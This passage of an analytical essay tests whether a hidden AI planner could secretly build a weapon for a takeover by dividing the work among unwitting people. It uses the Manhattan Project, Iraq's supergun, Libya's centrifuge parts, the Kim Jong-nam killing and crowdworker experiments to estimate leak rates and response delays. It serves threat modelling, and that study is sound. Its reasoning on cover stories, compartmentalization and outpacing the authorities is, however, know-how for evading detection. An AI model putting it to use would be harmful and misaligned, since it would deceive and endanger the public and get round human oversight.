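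Which figure is more realistic depends on how such schemes are discovered. If people inside give them away by talking, more people should mean more risk, but the number matters much less if outsiders notice something about the scheme as a whole, such as prices all rising in the same week. The ACFE durations support the lower figure, but only weakly, because of how the survey chose its cases.

Neither figure accounts for the differences between these crimes and a divided plan. Customers and suppliers lose money while a cartel or fraud is running, so they have a reason to complain. U3's laboratories pay their bills, and hardly anyone outside them is worse off until the attack. But a laboratory worker has less to lose by talking than a cartel member does. These differences affect the discovery rate in opposite directions, and the data don't show which effect is larger.

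In a fraud, the clerk who pays a false invoice in good faith most resembles an unwitting participant. Some clerks become suspicious, and they may be among the employees whose tips reveal so many frauds. To calculate an exposure rate from those tips, researchers would also have to count the clerks who never suspected anything, and ACFE's survey doesn't include those clerks.

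## The Manhattan Project as a test of compartmentalization

Records of cartels and frauds contain little evidence about people who do honest work without knowing what it is for. The Manhattan Project employed hundreds of thousands of such people, and its security officers counted the leaks. It wasn't a divided plan in the strict sense, because a government ran it and every employee knew there was a secret, but it shows how far compartmentalization can go and where it fails.

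### How Groves divided the work

Groves divided the work among separate guarded sites. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State produced the nuclear material, and the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Workers with low clearance generally wore red or blue badges, while white badges let Los Alamos scientists attend Oppenheimer's lectures on the project's progress.

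According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, people worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. The Army, which took over the project in 1942, extended this compartmentalization from the laboratories to construction and purchasing. It broke up blueprints so that no single reader could tell what a plant was for, and it split orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

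Most workers did not know exactly what their own plant was making. At one Oak Ridge plant, officials gave them a plausible but false account of the process and the product, and warned them that they were hearing it only because they needed it for their jobs. (The warning probably made the story easier to believe.)

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), takes the size of the workforce from a once-secret personnel report. The workforce peaked at 125,310 people in June 1944. But turnover was so high that the project hired about 610,000 people by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of them had joined by August 1945. Some people may be counted twice because they were hired twice.

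On the building sites, 17 to 20 per cent of the workers left each month, which implies an average stay of five or six months. These short stays limited how much each worker saw, but they also meant that several hundred thousand people went home able to talk about what they had seen.

### What leaked

In 2014, the US Department of Energy released the security volume of the *Manhattan District History*, the project's official account. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the project's agents handled over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached people who weren't supposed to have it. They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. FBI Studies (2014) calls the espionage cases confirmed, but the official history calls them suspected. Investigators never proved that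 an enemy agent was behind any of the sabotage cases. When inspectors found nails driven through power cables at Oak Ridge, the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

Most of the leaks were accidents. Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Leaked 1500 Times During World War II* describes one in which a secretary at Oak Ridge wrote to her uncle that the war would end quickly once "the product" was in use. She dropped the letter on a bus before she could post it, and lost her job.

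Other cases had nothing to do with the workforce. A religious pamphlet called *Startling Power* compared the energy in uranium with the greater energies of the Holy Spirit. A patent engineer read it and suggested that his company look into uranium. His boss asked the physicist Arthur Compton for advice, not knowing that Compton ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Security officers investigated and were relieved to learn that the pamphlet had prompted the inquiry.

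In *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, Wellerstein (2013) considers a newspaper story the most serious leak. John Raper, a columnist on the *Cleveland Press*, wrote about a "forbidden city" after a holiday in New Mexico, and his paper published the story in March 1944. He named Los Alamos and identified Oppenheimer as the man in charge. He also reported that people had heard huge explosions, and repeated local theories about poison gas and a beam that could stop aircraft engines.

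Raper had also heard that mechanics at Los Alamos were never allowed to finish a piece of work and had to pass it on to someone else. This was an exaggeration, though perhaps not a large one. Henry Smyth, a physicist who ran two of the project's divisions, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself. Wellerstein points out that dividing the work this way was itself a clue, because a spy could infer from it that the place was important.

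Groves stopped other papers from running the story, and the government's Office of Censorship persuaded *Time* magazine to drop a follow-up. Groves also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned the columnist was in his sixties.

The commander at Los Alamos told Groves that the leak was probably unavoidable. Thousands of local people had worked on the buildings, and the staff went into Santa Fe to shop. The late director of a school that used to occupy the site had told him that everyone in Santa Fe knew there was some kind of scientific project. People there had been curious for a few months, found out nothing more, and stopped guessing. They seem to have grown less suspicious with time, unlike the driver with his boxes.

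### Putting the pieces together

Wellerstein compares these leaks to pieces of a puzzle that an enemy could have assembled, and thinks the project was lucky. In an interview on the website of the radio station WQXR, Wellerstein adds that Axis intelligence in America was poor and that it is very hard to pick the truth out of a mass of rumours. Newspapers of the time also carried stories about freeze bombs and other fanciful weapons, so German intelligence would have had to know which story to believe.

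A few people did work out part of the secret. At a dinner party in March 1945, a naval lieutenant wondered aloud when the United States would use the atomic bomb, and mentioned that several thousand people were working on it in Tennessee. He told investigators that he had heard a lecture on atomic power at Harvard in 1942 and had read speculative articles since. He said that anyone who travelled for the government knew there was a great secret project in Tennessee, and that he had assumed it was connected to atomic power.

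The lieutenant had recognised the secret on his own, but his guess was only a leak because he was on the same side and didn't want to stop the project. If he had worked for Germany, it might have become an exposure.

People who know nothing about physics can also connect two facts. In his memoir *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman, one of the project's young physicists, recalls that the scientists at Princeton were told to buy their train tickets elsewhere, because a rush of passengers to Albuquerque would look odd at such a small station. Feynman reasoned that if everybody else did this, he could safely buy his ticket in Princeton. The man at the station, who had been handling crates for Albuquerque for weeks, immediately and correctly concluded that they were for Feynman, but he had no reason to tell anyone.

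### A leak rate per worker

The official history lets us estimate how often the workers leaked, which is harder to do for a cartel or a fraud. It counts 1,500 cases from September 1943 onward. If the count covers two years, and the project employed an average of 100,000 people at a time (somewhat below its peak), that is 1,500 cases in 200,000 person-years, or 0.75 per cent per person per year.

This figure is rough. The agents must have missed a great deal of loose talk, which makes it too low. But some cases began with outsiders, such as the patent engineer, and former workers could talk too, so counting only current workers pushes the rate up. If there were 300,000 current and former workers on average, the rate would fall to 0.25 per cent.

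Even so, a rate of 0.75 per cent, or 7,500 in a million, is about 1,800 times Grimes's lowest estimate of p and 30 times the highest. The rates differ because Grimes measured how often secrets came out, while the official history counted every known slip, and most slips went no further than an uncle or the people at a dinner table. Counting too many people can't explain the gap, because Grimes also divided by whole workforces.

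Groves knew that intelligence services learn a lot by combining scraps of published information. But in a passage of his memoirs reproduced in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), he wrote that, as far as his staff could discover, none of the security breaks in the press had attracted any particular interest. One of these breaks was a network radio programme about the possibility of an atomic explosion.

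If none of the 1,500 leaks became an exposure, and the leaks were independent, the chance of any given leak becoming one was probably below 1 in 500. At 1 in 500, there would have been at least one exposure 95 per cent of the time. Similarly, if there were no exposures in 200,000 person-years, the exposure rate was probably below 15 in a million per person per year. Grimes's lowest estimate of p is below this limit, but the highest is above it, since at that rate 49 exposures would be expected.

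However, the leaks were not independent, because they all had the same audience. If Germany had no capable agents in America, it would have missed all 1,500 leaks for the same reason. One competent reader of American newspapers might have noticed and connected several of them. The record is therefore closer to a single test of Axis intelligence than to 1,500 separate tests of whether leaks matter, and the figure of 1 in 500 is not a sound estimate for a plan with a different audience.

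The Soviet Union was better placed to recognise the project, and it did. Whether this counts as exposure depends on whether the Soviet Union could have stopped the work. It was an ally of the United States, and there is little sign that it wanted to stop the project rather than copy it.

### Los Alamos and the spies

The scientists could not make the bomb work in complete isolation. Oppenheimer's weekly meetings were the main exception to Groves's rules, and contacts between laboratories had to be negotiated. In June 1943, Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on exactly what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other, and named the people who could share it. To discuss the most sensitive subjects, someone from Los Alamos had to visit Chicago.

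Some scientists thought this caution did serious harm. Leo Szilard, one of the project's physicists, told Congress after the war that the project had taken too long to realise it could produce enough of one of the materials for a bomb. People in different compartments each had half of the answer, and Szilard believed the project could have had it eighteen months earlier. Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after about a month because he found the rules so depressing.

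Groves thought that the rules made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. Neither he nor Szilard was impartial, and nobody can check Szilard's estimate of eighteen months. But James Franck, who admitted that the Army had to be strict, also believed that secrecy had wasted talent and time.

An AI planner that had already solved the scientific questions, as in the vial scenario, would avoid Szilard's problem, but one that needed people to make discoveries would have to choose between slow progress and letting them talk to each other about their work.

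Because Los Alamos let people talk, spies there had more to give away. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came with the British team, learned a substantial part of the technical knowledge of the bomb and passed it to the Soviet Union. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, also passed on information. According to the government history, Soviet spying at Los Alamos was the most successful of the war, and the project's agents learned of it only in the late summer of 1945. A third spy, Ted Hall, also worked for the Soviet Union, which came out more than fifty years later, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF*.

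The meetings did not turn anyone into a spy, and Soviet agents also found helpers in the laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago despite compartmentalization. In Chicago, one of them had obtained considerable technical information by the time the FBI learned about him. But a scientist at Los Alamos could reveal much more than a machine operator at Oak Ridge.

Unlike the secretary who wrote to her uncle, the spies also knew who would want their information. A few people who understood the project and chose where to send its secrets therefore did far more damage than all the careless talk. This suggests that, in a divided plan, one assembler who works out the purpose is more dangerous to the planner than many gossiping drivers.

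The project's own officers concluded that their prompt action had prevented any substantial loss of information, according to a page of the official history quoted in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014). They had counted only the spies they caught. An AI planning a takeover could make the same mistake if it judged its secrecy by the leaks it knew about, as could a developer that judged its safety by the takeover plans it had found.

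### The danger at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge had trouble because people there knew too little. According to Feynman, Los Alamos sent the staff instructions for measuring the uranium they had processed, but the staff never got it right. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see what they were doing. The Army at first refused because its policy was to keep information about Los Alamos in one place.

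When Segrè did go, he saw people handling the material in a way that would be very dangerous once they had purified it, and he asked them whether it would explode. They hadn't known that it could. The Army took their alarm as proof that it should not have let any information reach them.

Army officers had considered the danger but wrongly concluded that the plant would never contain enough material to cause an accident. Los Alamos then sent Feynman to inspect the plant, and he found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of material in one room but missed others on the far side of the same wall. Each room might look safe to the people who worked in it, because the danger depended on the material in both rooms.

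A colonel wanted Feynman to give the Oak Ridge staff safety rules without explaining the reasons for them. Feynman answered that nobody could follow the rules without understanding how the material behaved. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos would take no responsibility for the plant unless the staff were told. The colonel asked for five minutes to think. According to the chemistry blog Chemjobber (2013), which retells the story, Oak Ridge listened.

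We have only Feynman's word for the confrontation, and he liked stories in which a junior scientist gets the better of an official. The government history supports the background to his story. It confirms that the Army restricted what the sites could tell each other, and reports that the Army's administrators generally wanted stricter limits than the civilians did.

If the account is right, compartmentalization failed at Oak Ridge for a reason that could also affect a divided plan. Instructions protect people only from dangers their author foresaw, and someone who doesn't know what he is handling can't spot the others. A planner that understood the hazards better than the Army did could write better instructions. But if it missed a hazard, the resulting accident would bring firefighters and inspectors, who would ask what everything was for.

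Feynman's solution required informing only a few technically able people. Oppenheimer had given him the names of those who had to be at the meeting, and they could then supervise the rest. The project could therefore give up some secrecy in one place and keep it almost everywhere else. This suggests that a planner facing a similar problem might need only one or two better-informed people, though they would be the ones most likely to work out the plan's purpose.

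### What a hidden planner would lack

The project's success is good evidence that large numbers alone don't make secrecy impossible. About half a million people helped build the bomb, and most of them seem to have learned the project's purpose from the news. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes people at the project's sites as shocked by the announcement in August 1945. Nobody surveyed them beforehand, so it isn't clear how many had guessed.

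However, the project had a lot of help that a hidden planner could not count on. The official history attributes its secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. Workers who saw something strange could also put it down to the war, and a reader of Wellerstein's article points out that the country was full of other secret war work. The war was a true explanation, though an incomplete one. A technician in a rented office in peacetime would have no such explanation for a client who never appeared.

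The press also cooperated. From June 1943, the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or any of a list of materials, and the project's staff read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines to see whether they complied. Groves was reluctant to approve the list because it revealed to every editor in the country what the government was interested in. His staff added some irrelevant materials as decoys. According to Wellerstein, a story that broke the rules still appeared every couple of weeks, but the censors could often stop it from spreading. A hidden planner could not ask newspapers to drop a story in this way, because the request itself would be bigger news.

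The project also had its own investigators. One agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years to watch suspects. When investigators identified Berkeley employees who were helping the Soviet Union, the laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted some and posted them where it could watch them.

Eleven branch offices sent their reports to a single headquarters, so in this case pooling the reports helped the people keeping the secret. A hidden planner would not receive such reports and might never learn that anyone was suspicious.

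The project's spending was harder to hide than its work. By early 1944, the project needed at least $600 million for the next financial year, and its leaders had to tell a few senior members of Congress what the money was for. In February 1945, Albert Engel, a congressman who had heard rumours of extravagance, refused to approve the War Department's funds without more information and demanded to see the sites. The Secretary of War needed another congressman's help to persuade Engel not to object in public, and promised Engel a visit to some of the installations. In May, Engel and four colleagues spent two days at Oak Ridge and left satisfied.

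Engel noticed something odd, asked about it and had some power to stop it, so he might well have ended an ordinary secret scheme. The project survived because its leaders could let him in and convince him that the money was well spent. If a bank asked an AI about its transfers, the AI would need a false answer that held up when checked.

A hidden planner would have some advantages over the Manhattan Project. It would not have to conceal whole towns, and it might need hundreds of people rather than hundreds of thousands. At a rate of 0.75 recorded leaks per 100 workers a year, the 200 workers in U3's laboratories would produce an average of only half a recorded leak in four months. They would probably talk more than the Manhattan Project's workers did, because they would have made no pledge of silence, but much of what they said would be harmless.

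A hidden planner would also be much easier to stop than the Manhattan Project. Even if Germany had read and understood Raper's article, it would have needed a way to attack a guarded site on another continent. A leak about the rented office would only have to reach someone with the authority to enter the building and switch off the machines.

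## Firms and people who were not told what they were helping to do

Workers on the Manhattan Project knew that they were keeping a secret. In three later cases, the organisers hid even the existence of a secret by giving people an ordinary but false purpose for what they were doing. Iraq bought parts of an enormous gun from British firms by presenting them as equipment for a petrochemical plant. A smuggling network paid a Malaysian factory to make parts for Libya's nuclear programme. Two women in Kuala Lumpur killed a man and said they had thought they were taking part in a television prank. How much some of these people knew or guessed is still in dispute.

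### Iraq's supergun

In the late 1980s Gerald Bull, an artillery designer who ran the Space Research Corporation (SRC) in Brussels, was working on two very long guns for Iraq. The larger would have been the biggest artillery piece in the world. The barrels had to be made in sections from huge steel tubes. Two English firms, Walter Somers in the West Midlands and Sheffield Forgemasters, received the orders for the tubes.

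The cover story was that the tubes were for a petrochemical plant. According to Hansard (1990), the record of debates in the British Parliament, Sheffield Forgemasters told officials that Iraq would use them to make polyethylene, a common plastic. This explanation fit the tubes because the process takes place under very high pressure. A simple check would also have supported the story. The trade secretary, Peter Lilley, told Parliament in December 1990 that the orders carried the number of a genuine petrochemical project, PC2 (Hansard, 1990). His department's export service had been promoting PC2 to British firms.

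Walter Somers had doubts almost from the start. In June 1988 Rex Bayliss of Walter Somers and Sir Hal Miller, a Conservative MP, took their concerns to the Department of Trade and Industry and the Ministry of Defence. According to an American embassy cable held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, Miller said the specifications for the pipes did not match their supposed use. Miller later told Parliament that he had offered, on the firm's behalf, either to drop the contract or to fulfil it so that the government could trace the goods, and that he had repeated the offer a year later.

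SRC asked a firm for two large tubes without explaining who the customer was or what the tubes were for, and the firm reported this to defence intelligence. Within weeks, a Ministry of Defence scientist came close to the answer, suggesting that the tubes might be pressure vessels, gun barrels or, less probably, parts for the nuclear industry. A Security Service note of 5 July 1988 records this. Sir Richard Scott, a judge who investigated British exports to Iraq, published extracts from the note, and The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure* (1996) reproduces them. The Security Service sent Scott the note in April 1993, having apparently only just found it in its files.

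### Why the early warnings led to nothing

The trade department told both firms that they didn't need export licences. It had received drawings from each of them in the summer of 1988, and Sheffield Forgemasters' inquiry in July concerned the same contract as Walter Somers' in August. The department failed to connect the two inquiries even though it had received both. In the earlier example of five desks, by contrast, the reports were scattered among bodies that had never heard of each other.

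Scott's explanation is mostly about poor record-keeping and failure to share information. The trade department made no written record of what Miller and Bayliss said, or of the advice it gave Walter Somers, so its licensing officials could not see that the two firms' orders were connected. Whitehall had a body for sharing this kind of information, the Restricted Enforcement Unit. Scott found that officials in the two departments and the Security Service had failed to use the available system for exchanging information. "Muddle undoubtedly had a part to play," he wrote, but the failures "went further than mere muddle".

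Walter Somers also reported an inquiry about aiming equipment, which has no obvious use in a plastics factory. The department rightly told the firm that it would not license such equipment, but did nothing more "in the absence of a connection between this and any other orders", as Lilley put it. Yet the same firm had already asked the department about tubes for the same part of the world.

Government secrecy made things worse by keeping information from the people deciding on licences. The Independent's *'Muddled' communications that left officials in the dark* describes periods when the relevant officials in the Foreign Office and the export licensing unit could not read intelligence reports because they were still waiting for security clearance.

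The official advice then became part of the cover story. David James, the chairman of Walter Somers' former parent company, told the Scott inquiry that he had noticed three odd pipes on a routine visit to the works, one with a muzzle like a siege gun in a comic strip. According to *Factory visit 'led to supergun discovery'* (Connett, 1993), the managing director reassured him that the pipes were for an Iraqi petrochemical plant and that the authorities knew all about them. The claim about the authorities was true but incomplete. A worker or visitor who became suspicious after the summer of 1988 would have heard that somebody better qualified had already looked into it.

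James was not satisfied, made some inquiries of his own and telephoned MI6, the British foreign intelligence service.

### How customs came to seize the tubes

The government also learned about the gun from people much closer to Iraq. In September 1989 Paul Grecian, an arms dealer, told a police officer he knew from a rugby club that Iraq was building a gun with a range of hundreds of miles. A month later he named Bull as its designer and said that Bull had hired 20 people, according to Blackhurst (1995), in *Chance and friendship led to discovery of Iraqi supergun*. MI6 mentioned the gun in its weekly digest on 5 December, and the prime minister saw the entry, but it was a shortened version with no hint that British companies were involved.

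By the end of 1989, one part of the government knew about a gun but not who was making it, while another had drawings of the tubes but didn't know they were for a gun. Lord Waddington, speaking for the government, said that a clear connection emerged only in the latter part of March 1990 (Hansard (1992)). By his account, parts had been leaving Britain since early 1989, and the last of them left on 5 April 1990. Customs officers at Teesport detained eight more tubes on 10 April.

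Accounts differ on what led customs officers to the shipment. James said that MI6 had been hunting for a bigger gun across Europe for a year after a tip from Israeli intelligence, and that he used banking contacts to trace it to Sheffield Forgemasters. Mackinnon and Bellamy, who reported on the seizure as it happened, wrote that customs officers had become suspicious of the export papers. The crates carried labels for an Iraqi petrochemical project. A gossip item in The Independent's *Diary* adds that MI6 called customs in late and didn't explain what to look for, so the officers assumed it was drugs and brought sniffer dogs. These versions can all be partly true, since a tip-off would give officers a reason to check the papers more closely.

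Ministers and Scott also disagree about when the government knew. According to Hansard, Lilley told Parliament in December 1990 that his department first learned in April of that year that the tubes were for military equipment. *100 damning criticisms by Scott that MPs must consider today* (Blackhurst, Cooper and Hellier, 1996) lists Scott's finding that the department knew in June 1988 that the Walter Somers order had "possible military implications". These statements could both be literally true, because the department could have known in 1988 that a military use was possible without being sure of it until 1990. But anyone who waits for certainty before investigating may never get it, and the department had more than six months to investigate between the first warning and the first shipment.

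Connett reports that Customs brought criminal charges against two businessmen, although lawyers had put the chance of success below 50 per cent. The charges were dropped in November 1990. Walter Somers was not wholly unwitting, since it suspected the order and said so. But it had a contract to fulfil, and the department's reply gave it an official reason to set its suspicions aside.

### What Iraq managed to build

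Iraq assembled the smaller gun and told United Nations inspectors that it had tested it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Releases Iraqi 'Supergun' Photos; Device to Be Destroyed*. The British government believed that the barrel tubes had come from Britain (Hansard (1991)), so the cover story lasted long enough for Iraq to build one of the two guns.

The larger gun came close to completion. Its barrel needed 52 sections, but according to a UN Photo caption, eight of them never left for Iraq, so the gun remained incomplete. Customs also detained eight tubes at Teesport, which suggests that the officers caught the last consignment. However, an inspector's diary in GulfLINK (1997), an American archive of Gulf War documents, lists "one complete" large gun at a storage site in October 1991. The caption fits the parliamentary record better, and the inspector may have counted a long row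 of tubes as a complete gun.

Even with all 52 sections, Iraq would still have had to join them, aim the gun and fire it without bursting the barrel, all without Bull, whom an unknown gunman shot dead in Brussels in March 1990. After the Teesport seizure, other governments stopped further parts in Turkey and elsewhere in Europe. The gun might well have failed even if customs had never opened a crate, but nobody in Britain could have relied on that.

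The case only partly supports the assembly objection. The people assembling the guns knew what they were building, and word of the project did reach an arms dealer with Iraqi contacts. But the assembly site, where the purpose of the tubes was easiest to see, was also the hardest place to intervene, because it was guarded and in northern Iraq, where British police could not go.

### The Malaysian factory and Libya's centrifuges

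Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's work on enriching uranium, ran a network that sold nuclear equipment abroad. Libya began buying from the network in 1997. It needed thousands of *centrifuges*, fast-spinning machines that separate the uranium useful for reactors and bombs from the rest.

In 2001 Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who worked for the network, offered a contract to Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company known as SCOPE. Dawn reports that the company admitted making the parts, but said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industries and had not known where they would end up. Malaysiakini's *Japans nuclear trail leads to Malaysia* reports that company officials also mentioned the car industry. Malaysian authorities maintained that Tahir had misled the company's executives.

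This story was easier to believe than the one about the Iraqi tubes. Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* (2004) reports that Malaysia's prime minister called the parts "generic" and said they had many uses outside the nuclear industry. Precision engineering companies routinely make components for other people's machines and seldom see the finished product.

The network also had someone working inside the factory. Tahir told police that one of his consultants had worked at SCOPE on the contract, according to Dawn's *Malaysia silent on fate of middleman*. An insider who understands the parts can check their quality and answer the staff's questions. Having such a person there also makes it harder to say what a company knew, since someone working inside it knew everything that mattered.

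There is no public record of anyone at SCOPE raising doubts about the order. British intelligence had suspected since about 2000, well before the seizure, that the network was supplying Libya. The agencies didn't act at once, partly because a quick arrest would have shown them only one piece of a large network. The delay was therefore partly deliberate, unlike the one in Britain in 1988.

On 4 October 2003 authorities examined a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, at Taranto in Italy. They found five containers bound for Libya, holding 25,000 centrifuge parts in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, according to the Taipei Times (2008). Apparently no one in the network had thought to keep the logo off the boxes. It is modest evidence that SCOPE did not know it was supplying a secret weapons programme, since a firm that knew would probably have used plain boxes.

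The news took five weeks to reach Malaysia's police. CIA and MI6 officers met the head of the police's Special Branch on 10 November 2003, according to a statement by the Inspector General of Police (2004). The prime minister promised an investigation "without fear or favour", and the police cleared SCOPE. Their finding may have persuaded fewer people because the company's owners included the prime minister's son, who had also been in business with Tahir. No court has found that the company knew what it was helping to do. Its ignorance is best treated as a claim that the police accepted and nobody has disproved.

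### Failing to assemble and failing to hide

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, two months after the seizure. It had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March, so the seizure may have hastened the decision without causing it.

Inspectors then found that, after six years of secret buying, Libya had ordered about 10,000 advanced centrifuges but had not received the parts to make complete ones. It had set up one group of nine older machines and said it had never enriched any uranium. Much of the other equipment was still in boxes. Components had come from Pakistan as recently as December 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Traces of Uranium Found in Libya* (2004).

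Libya couldn't turn what it had into a working plant even though nobody interfered with the deliveries for most of those years, so discovery did not cause this failure. A centrifuge plant needs thousands of precise machines running together, and people with the experience to find out why one of them has stopped. Buying the parts doesn't provide that experience. The programme is therefore little evidence of whether an assembler who wasn't told its purpose would have guessed it, because the Libyan technicians knew the purpose and lacked the skill.

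The concealment failed separately, and only partly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found that the authorities who seized the *BBC China* had missed one shipment of components. It reached Libya in March 2004, according to Business Recorder. Libya was cooperating by then and disclosed the delivery itself. If it had still been trying to build centrifuges, it would have kept the parts, and the agencies that had just broken up its supply line might have assumed they had seized everything.

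Some of the parts carried evidence of where they had been. Inspectors found particles of weapons-grade uranium on components in Libya, similar to contamination they had found in Iran, which was also suspected of buying from Khan. Even if a supplier keeps two customers from learning about each other, the same contamination can end up on both customers' equipment. Inspectors who get to examine that equipment can then learn more from it than from the person who delivered it.

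### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, two women approached Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, in an airport terminal in Kuala Lumpur and wiped a liquid nerve agent on his face. He asked airport staff for help and died on the way to hospital.

The women were Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam. Both said that men had hired them to play pranks on strangers for a hidden-camera show, and that they had thought this was another prank. They had already been paid for similar pranks in public places, Doan since December and Siti since January. The earlier pranks would have made the request at the airport seem routine. They also let the organisers see whether each woman would do as she was asked, without telling her what it was for.

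Neither woman reported a suspicion before the attack. If they believed the story, they had nothing to report except a silly, well-paid job. Together they worked for about three person-months, which gives about a 3 per cent chance of exposure at the invented rate of 1 per cent per person per month.

Malaysia's police chief said the women had known the liquid was toxic, and noted that they had gone straight to the toilets to wash their hands, though most people would wash off an oily liquid. In August 2018 a judge ruled that the evidence of a conspiracy was strong enough that both women had to present a defence. But in March 2019 prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Siti without explaining why. Doan pleaded guilty the following month to a lesser charge of causing injury, and left prison in May. No court decided whether the women had believed they were making a television programme.

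The plan required almost no assembly in public. Other people had made the nerve agent beforehand, and the women only had to bring it into contact with one man. This took a few seconds and worked the first time.

Security cameras had filmed the attack, and police arrested both women within three days. The police also identified four North Korean men who had been at the airport, but all four had left the country on the day of the killing. Prosecutors charged the men in their absence, and they have never stood trial. North Korea denies involvement.

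### Time, numbers and the delay before anyone acted

| Case | People said to be unwitting | Length of the operation | Assembly | From first suspicion to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supergun | Staff of two British firms, one of which had doubts | At least 22 months | Smaller gun built, larger one eight barrel sections short | 22 months |
| Libya's centrifuges | Staff of one Malaysian factory, among many suppliers | About six years | One small group of machines | More than three years |
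| Kim Jong-nam | Two women | About two months | None in public, then a few seconds | No known suspicion beforehand |

The delays in the last column matter as much as the exposure rates in the earlier models, which assume a plan fails as soon as the right person hears about it. In the supergun affair, about 21 of the 22 months passed before officials connected the firms' tubes with the gun. They then took two or three weeks to stop a shipment. A faster customs service would have made hardly any difference, but if officials had kept both firms' letters in one file, they might have stopped the whole order in 1988.

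A plan that takes less time than the authorities need to respond will succeed even if a participant reports it on the first day. In Clymer's story, U3's laboratories needed four months. If one of their workers had gone to the authorities at once, and the authorities had been as slow as Britain's were in 1988, the response would have come a year and a half after the weapon was ready. In Kuala Lumpur, the police had nothing to respond to until the plan had been carried out, so their excellent work came too late to help the victim.

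How odd the work looked seems to have mattered more than how many people took part. A few people at Walter Somers raised the alarm over tubes that were obviously wrong for their stated purpose, while no one in a whole factory is known to have questioned a large order for ordinary-looking parts. This is only an impression from three cases, and the two workforces differed in other ways. Walter Somers could ask a government department whether it needed a licence, which let it easily mention its doubts without accusing a customer of anything.

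All three organisers also were states or had a state's backing, if the police were right about the North Koreans. Iraq and Libya could do the incriminating work on their own territory, and the four men could fly home. An AI with a rented office would have no such country to work in or retreat to.

These cases have the same selection problem as the cartel studies, because only those that came to light are known. In the supergun case, firms became worried and wrote to the government. If the tubes had looked a little more like pipes, they would not have written. If Libya's parts had arrived and stayed hidden, SCOPE's accounts would still record them as an order from the oil industry.

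## Experiments on noticing, refusing and reporting

Experiments avoid this selection problem because the researchers set up the suspicious task themselves, so they can also count the people who say nothing about it. They usually test one step at a time between noticing a clue and stopping the plan, such as whether people refuse a dubious job or whether they report it.

### Paying strangers to do something harmful

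Amazon's Mechanical Turk is a website where clients pay strangers a few cents to do very small jobs, such as copying out the text in a picture. Clients and workers know almost nothing about each other, so the site is a reasonable model of how a hidden planner would hire people. In *Dirty Deeds Done Dirt Cheap*, Harris (2011) considered how clients might use such sites for unethical purposes that "may or may not be known to the participants".

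In 2014, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar ran an experiment with 1,140 workers, reported in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*. They posted two jobs under different client names, each paying five cents. The first was to copy out the text in a picture. The second sent workers to do the first job and then come back. When they only had to click a button on their return, 73.8 per cent of those who had done the first job came back and clicked it.

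In another version, the picture showed a credit card and the workers had to send its details to a stranger. When the card was an obvious fake, with a number beginning 01234 and the name "Card Holder", 62.1 per cent did so. When it was a photograph of a realistic card, which the researchers had also made up, 32.8 per cent did. Making the harm easier to see cut cooperation by about half, but about a third of the workers still sent the details.

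Some workers failed to come back for reasons other than refusal. More than a quarter dropped out even when they only had to click a button, perhaps because they lost interest. Workers weren't asked for their reasons. The drop of 29 percentage points between the two cards is therefore a better measure of refusal than the 67 per cent who didn't bring back the realistic card's details.

A planner could replace the people who refuse, but then more people would see the task. To get 20 sets of details, it would have to show the obvious fake to about 32 workers and the realistic card to about 61. In the second case, about 41 people would see the card without supplying details, and any of them could mention it to someone.

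Lasecki and colleagues also told some workers to give a particular answer to the other client's job. When the picture showed a scrawled "fun" that could pass for "sun", and the instruction was to type "sun", 75 per cent completed the task, about as many as in the baseline. When the picture clearly showed "length", only 28 per cent typed "sun" as instructed, and the rest typed the correct word. In a divided plan, a worker who ignored an instruction in this way would leave the planner with a faulty part and no warning.

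Some workers contacted the researchers about the suspicious job, but the paper doesn't count them, so its figures measure cooperation and not reporting.

Higher pay can overcome some of this reluctance. *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2015) reports a later series of experiments in which, again, about a third of workers would hand over details that looked sensitive. Better pay could double that proportion, which would bring it close to the figure for the obviously fake card.

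Harris and Srinivasan (2012), in *With a Little Help from the Crowd*, found that extra money had little effect on workers who didn't want clients to use their work for academic cheating. Most workers had no objection, so those who did may have been unusually firm. A planner that offered unusually high pay for an ordinary errand could also make people suspicious, and would give them something odd to talk about.

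People will also do things without knowing what they are for. Nicolas Christin and three colleagues paid people at home to download and run a program without telling them what it did, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *Paying People to Infect their Computers*. The participants had no way of knowing that the program was harmless. For one cent, 22 per cent of those who viewed the offer ran it. This figure can't be compared directly with the credit card results, which exclude people who saw the job and never started it. But a request to run an unexplained program is more suspicious than most fragments would be, since a planner can at least supply a cover story.

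### Refusing without reporting

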